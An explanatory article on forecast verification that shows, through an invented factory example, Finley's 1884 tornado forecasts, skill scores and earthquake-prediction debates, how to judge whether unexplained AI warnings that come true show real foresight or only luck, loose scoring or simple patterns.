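# Unexplained AI warnings that prove accurate: how to tell prediction from luck

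## What could explain a run of warnings that came true?

Some AI systems warn of harm without giving reasons, for example that a storm will hit a certain coast or that a certain machine is about to break. When some of these warnings come true, whoever has to decide what to do about the next one will want to know whether the system can foresee harm, or whether luck, generous scoring or something else explains its record. Meteorologists call this kind of checking forecast verification, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

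Such a forecast mattered for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in late October 2025. A week before landfall, forecasting models disagreed about where the storm would go. According to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), an AI model from Google DeepMind correctly predicted both its path and its strength, Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. Google DeepMind (2026) credits the model with helping the US National Hurricane Center forecast, for the first time, that a storm still at Category 1 would reach Category 5. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, rated the model the best guidance of the season but still called AI models "something like a black box to a forecaster", meaning that the forecaster does not know how the data led to the forecast.

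The OECD's *Unfounded AI prediction of global blackout in 2027* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that various AI tools predicted a global blackout on 27 April 2027 and that the prediction spread fear across social media. Energy experts dismissed it because there was no scientific evidence for it. Someone who sees only the message will have trouble telling it from the hurricane forecast, since both give a harm and a time but no argument. Even if the blackout happens that day, that alone won't show whether any of the tools foresaw it.

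### A factory with 20 machines

In an invented example, a factory runs 20 machines for 50 weeks. Of these 1,000 machine-weeks (one machine running for one week), 50 contain a dangerous failure. An AI system with access to the factory's data sends 20 messages during the year, each like "Do not run machine 7 this week". The messages go into a sealed file that nobody reads until the year is over, so they don't affect how the machines are run. Six of the 20 messages name a machine that failed dangerously in the week the message was sent.

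A *warning* here is a statement that a stated harm will happen to a stated thing or place within a stated time. The factory messages only just qualify. They name the machine and the week but not the harm, so the manager has to take them to mean that the machine will have a dangerous failure before the week ends. "Be careful with the machines" would not qualify, because nothing that happened could show it to be wrong.

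A warning followed by the harm is a *hit*, a warning not followed by it is a *false alarm*, and a harm that came without a warning is a *miss*. A machine-week with neither a warning nor a failure is a *correct negative*, a term used in the World Meteorological Organization's guide *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*. Giving no warning also counts as a forecast, and the factory system gave none in 980 machine-weeks.

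| | Dangerous failure | No dangerous failure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 6 hits | 14 false alarms | 20 |
| No warning | 44 misses | 936 quiet weeks correctly left alone | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *success rate* is the share of warnings that are hits (6 of 20, or 30 percent). The *detection rate* is the share of harms that the system warned of (6 of 50, or 12 percent). The *base rate* is how often the harm happens in all comparable cases, warned of or not (50 of 1,000, or 5 percent). The total number of cases the system got right is nearly useless when the harm is rare. The factory system was right about 942 machine-weeks in 1,000, but a system that never sent a warning would have been right about 950.

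Names for the success rate and the detection rate vary by field. Medical papers call them positive predictive value and sensitivity; *Methodological Considerations for Studies Evaluating Bleeding Prediction Using Hemostatic Point-of-Care Tests*, on heart surgery, defines both. The NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's *Forecast Verification Glossary* uses success ratio and probability of detection. WMO gives "hit rate" as another name for the detection rate, though a newcomer would probably take it to mean the success rate.

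It is easy to confuse the share of events that were predicted with the share of warnings that came true. UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023) describes an AI system that made weekly earthquake forecasts in China for 30 weeks, with 14 hits, eight false alarms and one miss. The university announced that the system had correctly predicted 70 percent of earthquakes. But the system predicted 14 of 15 earthquakes, or 93 percent, and 14 of its 22 warnings, or 64 percent, came true. The 70 percent may be a competition score that also took account of location and magnitude, but the university did not explain it in the announcement. Nor did it give a base rate, so a reader cannot tell how many hits to expect by chance.

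That omission matters because the success rate changes with the base rate even when the system stays the same. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* makes this point about hospital alarms for deteriorating patients. Suppose an alarm goes off for 99 percent of the patients who will deteriorate and stays quiet for 99 percent of those who will not. If half the patients on a ward deteriorate, almost every alarm is right. If 2 in 100 do, about a third of the alarms are false. So the factory's 30 percent can't be judged good or bad without the base rate.

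### Where six hits could come from

There are at least six ways to get the factory's six hits, and a real record may well mix several of them.

The system may have been lucky. With 50 failures scattered over the year, 20 messages sent at random times would produce one hit on average. The NOAA glossary calls this a "hit due to chance". Six hits is well above that average, but improbable runs do happen, and people hear about those rather than the ordinary ones.

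The warnings may also follow a simple pattern that anyone could use. Perhaps machine 7 is the oldest in the building and breaks every couple of months. A rule like "warn about whichever machine failed most last year" might then do as well as the AI system. Such hits are not luck and will probably continue, but they give no reason to think that the system adds anything to the rule. Forecasters call what a system does add *skill*. The WMO defines it as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, generally an unskilled one such as random chance, the long-run average or the assumption that nothing will change.

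Scorers can count more hits if they match warnings to events loosely after the fact. If the message covered machine 7 this week, a scorer who already knows what happened could easily accept a failure of machine 7 the following Tuesday, or a failure of machine 8 because the two share a drive belt. The scorer could also accept a jam that stopped machine 7 for an hour and that someone later decides was dangerous. Four such decisions would turn two hits into six. In the earthquake trial, the 14 hits fell within about 200 miles of the predicted spots, and a circle of that radius covers some 125,000 square miles. Wide limits are fair if the scorers set them beforehand and allow for how often an arbitrary guess would fall inside them.

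A fourth possibility is *leakage*, in which information about the outcome reaches the system by a route it would not have in real use, or from people who already suspect the harm. Suppose a technician hears a grinding noise and types "check machine 7" into the maintenance log, which is part of the system's data. The system's warning then repeats the technician's suspicion without showing where it came from. Tests on past data allow a cruder form of leakage, because the outcomes already exist while researchers are building the model. The Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* (2023), about the same earthquake project, describes earlier AI work on earthquake prediction as all retrospective, which left researchers free to keep adjusting a model until it fitted. The competition prevented this by requiring forecasts in real time.

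The manager may also be looking at one system out of many. If a vendor had installed 500 worthless systems in 500 factories and shared only the best record, the six hits would be luck, and nothing in the factory's table would reveal that. UT Austin reports that its earthquake system came first out of 600 designs. That is an achievement, but it also raises the question of how well the best of 600 would have done by luck.

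The system may also have foresight. It may have detected a real sign of coming failure, such as a slight change in vibration, that no simple rule uses. It could do this without understanding machines. AI hurricane models extract patterns from historical records instead of solving physical equations as older models do, and Franklin thinks these patterns are too subtle for a person to find unaided. Foresight is also plausible for an AI system in 2026, when people argue over whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters of world events. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, thinks the enthusiasm goes beyond what has been measured. The only leaderboard that compares the two, Hatch writes, relies on human forecasts that are two years old and that answered different questions from the ones AI models now get.

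All of this assumes that nobody acted on the warnings, which is why the factory's file stayed sealed. If the foreman had read "Do not run machine 7 this week" and switched the machine off, the warning would have counted as a false alarm, even if the machine would have failed had it kept running. A foreman who obeyed every message could turn all six hits into false alarms. Hurricane forecasts are simpler to check because people's responses to them don't change the storm.

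### What the missing reasons take away

A mechanic can check the warning "The main bearing on machine 7 is overheating" today with a thermometer, before anything breaks. If an AI system gives only the warning "Do not run machine 7 this week", the mechanic can do little except wait. Butts (2020), a former philosophy lecturer, complains more generally that nobody can work out why such a system was right or wrong.

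The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, but the list applies fairly well to AI systems. The factory manager has no arguments to assess. Agreement from a second AI system would help only if it reached its answer somewhat independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, which makes their agreement worthless as evidence, and two systems built from the same data might be closer to that case than they look. An outside engineer's appraisal would help, but for an opaque system it would be based mostly on past results. The vendor's interests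 are clear and give the manager reason for caution, but they don't show whether the warnings are any good. That leaves the track record, which Goldman thought might be the layperson's best evidence even in ordinary cases.

Goldman's defence of track records rests on the fact that a layperson may find a question impossible to answer at one time and easy at another. In 2001, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have some special way of knowing, and the layperson can conclude this without learning what that way is. A warning about Machine 7 can be checked in the same way, because by Friday night the whole factory knows whether the machine failed.

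This reasoning is weaker when applied to short warnings, for a reason found in Goldman's own text. Many of the questions that experts answer have an enormous number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. But "Will machine 7 fail this week?" has only two possible answers, so a single correct warning is weak evidence. The manager needs many such warnings, along with a record of the failures and the periods without a warning.

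### Right once and right again

The table shows that the factory system was right six times in 20 last year. Whether it will do as well again depends on what explains those six hits. If they were luck, or the best result picked from 500 files, next year's 20 messages will probably include about one hit. If they came from machine 7's age, next year may look just as good, but the factory could get the same result from the card alone. If they came from a technician's notes, the hits will continue as long as the technician keeps writing notes.

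Melissa alone has the same problem. When many models disagree about a storm, one will be closest whatever the storm does, and it will look prescient afterwards. The rest of the DeepMind model's record is better evidence. In Franklin's comparison for the whole 2025 Atlantic season, it had the lowest overall track error of the common models. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported from Franklin's figures that by early September it was again the most accurate publicly available model for storm tracks in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. The National Hurricane Center added it in 2026 to some of its consensus aids, which blend several models, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Forecasters came to rely on it without first finding out how it reaches its forecasts.

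People can expect a system to be right again and still expect it to be wrong sometimes. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the Center, told the same reporters that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, so the specialists still weigh the models against each other.

The earthquake team also came second in the same competition in 2021, the year before it won, and two high finishes are much harder to put down to luck than one. They are still weaker evidence than they seem, because a team can beat 600 rivals without beating a simple rule based on where earthquakes usually happen. Both results also come from one country. Jackson School of Geosciences' *Forecasting Earthquakes With AI*, from late 2024, said it was still unknown whether the approach would work elsewhere. The researchers planned to try it next in Texas, which has frequent small earthquakes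 and more than six years of continuous recordings.

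## How often would the warnings have come true by chance?

Twice a day from March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains would be favourable for tornadoes over the following hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) sets out the results in the same kind of table as the factory's.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
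| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged the experiment by the share of forecasts that were correct, which was 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2 percent. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote a letter to *Science* whose writer, identified only as "G.", said an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could score 95 percent by the same method.

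Gilbert was right about the percentage, but his reply shows only that Finley had picked a bad measure, not whether Finley could forecast tornadoes. Finley gave 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. Someone who always says "no tornado" never warns anybody, yet gets 44 more forecasts right (72 minus 28), because a needless warning and a missed tornado lower the percentage equally. Anyone willing to accept three false alarms for each correct warning would prefer Finley's forecasts.

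### What a guesser would have scored

Gilbert went on to work out a fairer comparison. Suppose Finley had issued the same 100 tornado forecasts but scattered them at random over the 2,803 occasions. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of those occasions, a base rate of 1.8 percent, so each random forecast would have had a 1.8 percent chance of being a hit. The number of hits to expect by luck is the number of warnings multiplied by the base rate:

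100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8

Finley had 28 hits, a little over 15 times what luck would give, and Ebert and Milne conclude that the forecasts were skilful. Gilbert used the word "skill" for the hits beyond the guesser's, and Murphy credits him with introducing it. Beating the guesser is a modest achievement, though, because the guesser scatters warnings over calm and stormy days alike. Another critic, Henry Hazen, pointed out in 1887 that tornadoes are much more likely on about 50 days a year.

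The base rate in this calculation comes from the same three months as the forecasts. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton thought it should come from earlier years, and Murphy agrees that the same-period rate understates skill, because the forecaster gets no credit for realising that the season is unusual. But the same-period rate is safer for ruling out luck, because in an exceptionally violent spring even random warnings will get more hits than the long-run average would suggest.

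The climatologist Wladimir Köppen checked forecasts by comparing what happened after opposite ones, which takes hardly any arithmetic. In Hamburg in the summer of 1883, cold weather followed 54 percent of the month-ahead forecasts of cold and 50 percent of the month-ahead forecasts of warmth, so those forecasts were little help in predicting cold. For daily forecasts the figures were 95 and 8 percent. Finley's forecasts pass this check too, since tornadoes followed 28 percent of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9 percent of the others.

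The counts are approximate. Finley relied on about 800 reporting stations and admitted that their reports were incomplete, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct predictions of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Two scores that subtract luck

Finley's detection rate was 28 of 51, or 55 percent. Taken alone, a detection rate is easy to inflate, because anyone who forecasts a tornado everywhere, every day, will reach 100 percent. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a remedy in November 1884, which was to subtract the share of quiet occasions on which Finley wrongly forecast a tornado:

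Peirce score = hits / all harms − false alarms / all cases without harm

= 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

Peirce derived the score by imagining that an infallible prophet makes some fraction of the forecasts and a guesser makes the rest. The guesser warns equally often whether or not a tornado is coming, so the subtraction cancels the guesser's contribution and leaves the prophet's fraction. Finley's record is what one would expect if the prophet had made 52 percent of the forecasts. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, puts the standard error of the score at 0.069, so the score is more than seven standard errors above zero, the average for a guesser.

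The Heidke score starts from Finley's own measure, the number of correct forecasts. A guesser who issued 100 "tornado" and 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts at random could expect 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct forecasts of no tornado, or 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all. The score compares Finley's gain over the guesser with the gain that perfect forecasts would have made:

Heidke score = (correct forecasts − correct by luck) / (all forecasts − correct by luck)

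= (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 0.36

The guesser would have made about 147 mistakes and Finley made 95, which is 36 percent fewer. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out this score in 1888, almost 40 years before Heidke, but did not claim it had scientific value. Doolittle thought that averaging success at two such different kinds of forecast was pointless, and that removing the luck from the average only made this harder to see.

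Always saying "no tornado" scores zero on both measures, so either one shows that this strategy has no skill. Both also penalize withdrawing tornado forecasts at random, which the plain percentage rewards. Stephenson imagines Finley tossing a coin after each tornado forecast and withdrawing about half of them. The percentage correct rises from 96.6 to 97.4, although the coin tosses have nothing to do with the weather, while both skill scores fall to 0.26.

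The two scores treat false alarms differently. If Finley had issued 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same 28 hits, the Heidke score would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.23 and the Peirce score only from 0.52 to 0.50. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, explains that the Peirce score approaches the plain detection rate when the harm is rare. This happens because the formula divides the false alarms by the very large number of quiet cases.

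Stephenson calls this a weakness. Ebert and Milne regard it as a virtue, at least for rare and severe harms, because failing to warn of an avalanche is usually much worse than warning of one that doesn't come. They compare two imaginary forecasters who each make five hits and six mistakes. Forecaster A has one miss and five false alarms, and B has five misses and one false alarm. The Heidke score rates them equal at 0.62, while the Peirce score gives A 0.82 and B 0.50. (The comparison isn't quite clean, since A faced six harms and B ten.)

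A miss should usually count for more than a false alarm, but the Peirce score decides how much more solely from how rare the harm is, ignoring what a failure or a needless stoppage costs. With 51 tornadoes and 2,752 quiet occasions, one miss lowers Finley's score as much as 54 false alarms. In the factory, with 50 failures and 950 quiet machine-weeks, one miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. A forecaster who wanted the highest possible Peirce score would warn whenever the chance of a tornado was above the 1.8 percent base rate, and the frequent false alarms would exasperate most of the public.

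Ebert and Milne's second argument for the Peirce score is that forecasters try to fit their forecasts to the weather, which they can't change. A score should therefore start from the harms that occurred and count how many the forecaster predicted. That seems right for grading a forecaster, but someone who has just received a warning needs the success rate, which is how often harm follows a warning.

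Neither score allows a fair comparison between warnings of common harms and warnings of very rare ones. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) used six years of rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland and repeatedly raised the amount of rain that counted as an event. In weather forecasting, the detection rate falls toward zero as events become rarer, and both scores fall with it, even if the forecasts remain much better than guessing. This gives the misleading impression that nobody can forecast rare events. A Peirce score of 0.1 for a once-in-a-decade flood could reflect more ability than 0.3 for an ordinary wet day. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, offer replacements meant to avoid the problem.

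### Six hits where luck would give one

The factory system had six hits, when luck would give one on average. How surprising that is depends on how much the number of hits varies by chance. If each of the 20 warnings has an independent 5 percent chance of coming true, the probabilities are as follows.

| Hits in 20 warnings | Probability by luck |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 19% |
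| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 6 or more | 0.03% |

The calculation for the last row starts with the 38,760 ways to choose which six of the 20 warnings come true. Each has a probability of 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴, so the chance of exactly six hits is about 0.030 percent. Adding the chances of seven or more brings the total to 0.033 percent, or about 1 in 3,000. People often confuse this figure, the probability that a guesser would get at least six hits, with the probability that the system is a guesser.

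Independence matters here because failures can cluster. Suppose the system had instead sent all 20 warnings in a single week, one for each machine, and a power surge that week had broken six machines. The factory averages one failure a week, so luck would still give one hit on average. But if one week in the 50 had six failures, someone who picked a week at random would have had a 1 in 50 chance of six hits. Finley's record has a milder form of the same weakness, because one storm system can bring tornadoes to several neighbouring districts in an afternoon. His 28 hits, against 1.8 expected by chance, leave a wide margin for this clustering.

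The factory system's Peirce score is only 0.11 and its Heidke score 0.15, far below Finley's, even though its success rate of 30 percent is slightly above Finley's 28 percent. The difference comes from the 44 failures it missed. A manager deciding whether to stop machine 7 may not mind, since failures followed warnings at six times the base rate. But the manager can't assume that a machine without a warning is safe, because such machines failed in 44 of 980 machine-weeks, or 4.5 percent, which is hardly better than the 5 percent for all machine-weeks.

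### Why most warnings of a rare harm are false alarms

Rarity accounts for most of Finley's 72 false alarms in 100 warnings, as it did for the hospital alarm's. The effect is much stronger when the harm is rarer. If a harm happens in 1 case in 1,000, a test that catches 90 percent of harms and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe cases will be right in only 1.8 percent of its warnings. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 harms, of which the test catches 90, and 99,900 safe cases, of which it flags 4,995. That makes 90 hits in 5,085 warnings.

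The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

success rate = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + share of safe cases flagged × (1 − base rate))

The table applies it to the same test at other base rates.

| How often the harm happens | Success rate of the same test |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
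| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |

Catching more of the harms would barely raise the share of warnings that come true. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, even a test that caught every harm would be right in only 2 percent of its warnings. For half the warnings to be right, the test would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 safe cases, instead of the current 1 in 20.

A warning from this test multiplies the odds of harm by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent), whatever the base rate. Finley's warnings multiplied the odds of a tornado by 21, so by this measure they were slightly more informative than the test. If tornadoes had struck on half of all occasions, about 95 percent of his warnings would have come true. Warnings that come true only 1.8 percent of the time may still be worth having if they are easy to check. Nichols, a contributor to the Finley debate, wrote in 1890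 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might well justify a tornado warning, because so much more is at stake.

When the predicted event is rare, it is also easy to mislead a buyer with true figures. Forecasters call the share of warnings that are false the false alarm *ratio*, and the share of safe cases wrongly flagged the false alarm *rate*. Finley's ratio was 72 percent and his rate was 2.6 percent. A vendor who quotes only the rate will leave many people thinking that nearly every warning comes true.

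The official targets for American tornado warnings cover the false alarm ratio, the detection rate and how far ahead the warnings come. Commerce Department OIG's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the weather service had met its false alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its detection target. Forecasters can generally reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but they then detect fewer tornadoes, so both figures are needed to judge the warnings.

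### Ten of the last three floods

AI has made weather forecasts cheap enough for small companies to produce, and the governments and charities that pass forecasts on to farmers often can't tell the good ones from the bad. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, fear that cheap, poor forecasts will drive out useful ones, and propose common rules for evaluating them. In one of their invented examples, a group's model has predicted the starting dates of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests heavily and prepares a major response to the next flood the model predicts, but that flood never comes. The model had predicted "10 of the last 3" floods, meaning that it had also predicted floods that didn't happen. The phrase adapts the economist Paul Samuelson's joke that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five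 recessions.

The group's evaluation covered only the harms that happened. A program that predicted a flood every day would have scored three out of three. A warning service that mentions a harm very often can benefit in a similar way. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* notes that in 2022, 43 percent of Canada's severe thunderstorm warnings included a reminder that such storms can produce tornadoes, far more often than tornadoes occur. Anyone who counted those reminders as tornado warnings could credit the service with hits that took little skill.

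Aitken and colleagues would require evaluators to state how often the event happens and, for yes-or-no forecasts, to give a full table that includes false alarms and misses. They would also have evaluators run the model on the schedule it would follow in real use, such as weekly, instead of starting it a week before each known flood. A model that is run only before floods can't raise false alarms.

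The example makes its model look a little worse than it is. Taken literally, "10 of the last 3" means three hits and seven false alarms. If the model made a forecast every week for ten years (520 weeks), and three of those weeks brought a flood, then ten random warnings would produce 10 × 3 / 520 = 0.06 hits on average. Three hits would be about 50 times the number expected by chance, with no flood missed, which is a better record than Finley's. The agency's mistake was to prepare as though a flood were nearly certain, when on that record a flood follows about three predictions in ten.

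## What simple rule must the system beat?

The base rate is an average over quiet and dangerous periods. Earthquakes come in bursts, floods tend to follow wet months, and a machine that jammed yesterday is more likely than others to break today. Anyone who warns only during dangerous periods will be right more often than the base rate would suggest, even if they know nothing that other people don't. Gilbert's random guesser can therefore be too easy to beat.

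In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) note that the rule "if it rains today, predict rain tomorrow; otherwise predict none" works fairly well, and that a meteorologist's forecasts have little value if they can't beat it. They then wrote a similar rule for earthquakes and applied a test that seismologists commonly use.

### A rule without insight that passes the test

The rule predicts that every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. Following it takes only a list of recent earthquakes and a map. The Harvard catalogue for 2000–2004 lists 2,013 such earthquakes, so the rule gave 2,013 warnings.

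Large earthquakes almost always have aftershocks, so predicting those is no achievement. If every later earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more had counted, the rule would have had 320 successes. Luen and Stark left out the 235 earthquakes that followed a larger one nearby, which left 85 successes, about 4 percent of the earthquakes in the list.

The test keeps the place and size of each earthquake but shuffles the dates at random. The warnings stay unchanged, and the tester counts how many earthquakes now fall inside them. Luen and Stark did this 1,000 times, and no shuffle gave more than 48 successes. By the usual standards, that makes the actual count of 85 highly significant, with a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 of getting that many by luck. The warnings can't have succeeded by being broad either, since together they covered less than 0.04 percent of the space and time in the study.

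| Years and smallest magnitude | Earthquakes | Successes | Most successes in 1,000 reshufflings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004, 5.5 | 445 | 30 | 28 |
| 2004, 5.8 | 207 | 7 | 10 |
| 2000–2004, 5.5 | 2,013 | 85 | 48 |
| 2000–2004, 5.8 | 996 | 29 | 19 |

Even in the weakest case, the 207 earthquakes of 2004, about 4 percent of the reshufflings did as well as the rule, so the result passes the usual 5 percent threshold.

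Luen and Stark blame the test, because it holds the predictions fixed while the earthquakes vary. Suppose an earthquake strikes a stretch of coast on 1 March and a bigger one follows on 10 March. The rule triggers a warning on 1 March, which counts as a success. If the test then moves the first earthquake to August and the second to the following May, the warning stays on 1 March, when no earthquake has prompted it. Under the rule, the warning would have come in August instead.

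Reissuing the warnings for each reshuffled list would not fix the test. Random dates break up the bursts, so few earthquakes in the new lists would closely follow another in the same place, and the real record would still look remarkable. The test detects only that earthquakes cluster, which seismologists already knew.

Some published calculations also ignore the way earthquakes cluster in time. In 1999 Kossobokov and colleagues claimed to have predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more that struck around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, and put the probability of doing so by chance below 1 percent. Their calculation allowed for some places having more earthquakes than others, but not for clustering in time. The predictions may still have had merit, but the low probability they calculated is weak evidence of it.

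Luen and Stark's remedy is to keep the real earthquake record unchanged and count how many of those earthquakes a simple rule would have predicted. The comparison is fair only if the system's warnings and the rule's cover about the same amount of space and time, so the tester adjusts them to match before counting the earthquakes each set predicted. Area can mislead, because a warning for a quiet desert takes up as much of the map as one for a busy fault. Some researchers therefore weight each place by its past earthquakes.

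Stark had earlier suggested a way to reduce the number of warnings from a rule that warns too often. After each earthquake that would trigger a warning, the tester tosses a biased coin and issues the warning only if it lands heads. By comparing the system with this rule, the tester no longer credits the system for the clustering of earthquakes. A system that catches 90 earthquakes where the rule catches 85 may still just have been lucky.

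### Six hits against a better guesser

Suppose the factory logs minor faults, such as jams and blown fuses. Over the year, 100 of the 1,000 machine-weeks began just after a minor fault.

| | Machine-weeks | Dangerous failures | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just after a minor fault | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All others | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The manager opens the sealed file and finds that all 20 warnings named machines that had just had a minor fault. Someone who picked 20 weeks at random from those just after a minor fault would get four hits on average, not one. With a 20 percent chance of a hit for each warning instead of 5 percent, the probability of six or more hits is 0.196, or about 1 in 5.

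At the 5 percent base rate, the probability of six or more hits was about 1 in 3,000. If all 20 warnings had named machines without a recent fault, the fair comparison would be 3.3 percent, and the probability would be about 1 in 28,000. The manager therefore has to know whether the warnings follow recent faults before deciding how impressive the hits are.

The rule "stop any machine that has just had a minor fault" would have produced 100 warnings, with 20 hits and 80 false alarms. It would have beaten the AI system on both the Peirce score (0.32 to 0.11) and the Heidke score (0.21 to 0.15), but it would have stopped machines five times as often, which may be more than the factory can accept. Applied to a random one in five of those faults, the rule would give about 20 warnings and four hits. The AI system got six hits from the same number of warnings, a lead that luck alone would produce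 about one year in five.

The card may not be the best simple rule. Perhaps 30 of the 100 faults were on the three oldest machines, and nine of those 30 led to dangerous failures. A rule that warned only after those faults would be right 30 percent of the time, as often as the AI system. But if the manager searches the same year's records for such a rule, some rule will fit by chance, so the search should use earlier years. In other fields, a baseline may already exist, such as prediction market prices for AI systems that forecast world events.

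### The Greek telegrams

The rule doesn't help if nobody agrees on how many hits the system had. In the 1980s the VAN group (Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos) began predicting earthquakes in Greece from electrical signals in the ground. In 1996 *Geophysical Research Letters* published a series of papers debating whether the method worked. Luen and Stark report that the participants could not even agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted, much less on whether that number was surprising.

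Aceves, Park and Strauss report in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* that VAN's predictions for 1987–1989 succeeded 67.9 percent of the time. Predictions drawn at random from the earthquake catalogue succeeded 37.2 percent of the time on average, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of random draws did as well as VAN. The gap is large, but the rule for matching predictions to earthquakes must be generous, since more than a third of random predictions succeeded under it.

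Kagan (1996), in *VAN Earthquake Predictions*, agreed that VAN formally beat chance on the Greek catalogue, but found that a simple rule based on clustering, much like the one Luen and Stark later used, did as well or better. When Kagan removed dependent earthquakes, those in the same sequence as another, VAN's advantage over chance was no longer significant. Kagan attributed VAN's success either to clustering or to changes the VAN group made to its prediction rules afterwards.

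Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, rejected both explanations. They objected that Kagan had left out several successful predictions and chosen an arbitrary minimum magnitude. They also found that VAN's advantage remained significant without the dependent earthquakes, although Kagan had made the same correction to the same catalogue and reached the opposite conclusion.

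They could do so because, according to *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, the telegrams did not fully specify the predicted earthquakes. The paper also states that every published evaluation relied on subjective decisions made after the fact. In *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, Kagan and Jackson (1996) likewise wrote that one of the main issues in the debate was which earthquakes to count as predicted.

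In an earlier paper, *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors*, Mulargia and Gasperini attributed VAN's apparent success to chance. They also found that after earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, VAN tended to issue predictions with the same location and magnitude, too often for coincidence. This doesn't prove that the earthquakes prompted the predictions. But Luen and Stark's rule, which warns only after an earthquake, would produce the same pattern. Because earthquakes cluster, comparing either method with the average base rate would overstate its skill.

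### AI earthquake forecasts and the rules they faced

UT Austin's AI system won an earthquake-prediction trial in China, with 14 hits, eight false alarms and one miss over 30 weeks. Communications of the ACM's *Can We Predict Earthquakes?* describes a network of 150 stations in China that recorded ground vibrations and electromagnetic disturbances. The researchers extracted 95 features from every ten minutes of data, or almost 100,000 a week, and compressed them with a standard statistical technique. One model predicted whether an earthquake would occur the following week, and another predicted its magnitude. Both used random forests, a well-established method that combines many decision trees.

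If the system made one forecast a week, and no week had more than one qualifying earthquake, then it also correctly gave no warning in seven quiet weeks. That would make it right in 21 of 30 weeks, or 70 percent, which is probably where the university's headline figure comes from. Half the weeks would then have had an earthquake, so a program that warned every week would have been right 50 percent of the time. Placing 22 warnings at random in the 30 weeks would give 11 hits on average, and 14 or more about 2 percent of the time. On timing alone, the system did better than a typical guesser, but several guessers among 600 entries could have matched it.

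The AI system had to predict where earthquakes would happen as well as when. On the map that UT Austin published, some predicted locations are close to the real earthquakes and others are hundreds of kilometres away. The trial took place in a seismically active part of southwestern China, where predicting an earthquake near the most active fault every week, or repeating the location of the latest earthquake, might often come within 200 miles. The university's announcement gives no score for either rule, so we can't tell from its figures whether the system found anything in the ground signals that a list of past earthquakes would not have supplied.

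Nobody seems to have settled the matter since. The US Geological Survey told Communications of the ACM that it was too soon to say whether the work was a breakthrough, and Sergey Fomel, one of the researchers, said it was hard to tell how far the early results would generalize. *Seismic challenge for AI*, in the New Indian Express, reported in July 2026 that the model had not yet shown the same success in other regions or over longer periods.

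Other AI earthquake models have faced a stronger opponent than Luen and Stark's rule. The *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* model, or ETAS, turns clustering into numbers:

expected rate of earthquakes = background rate + sum of the contributions of all past earthquakes

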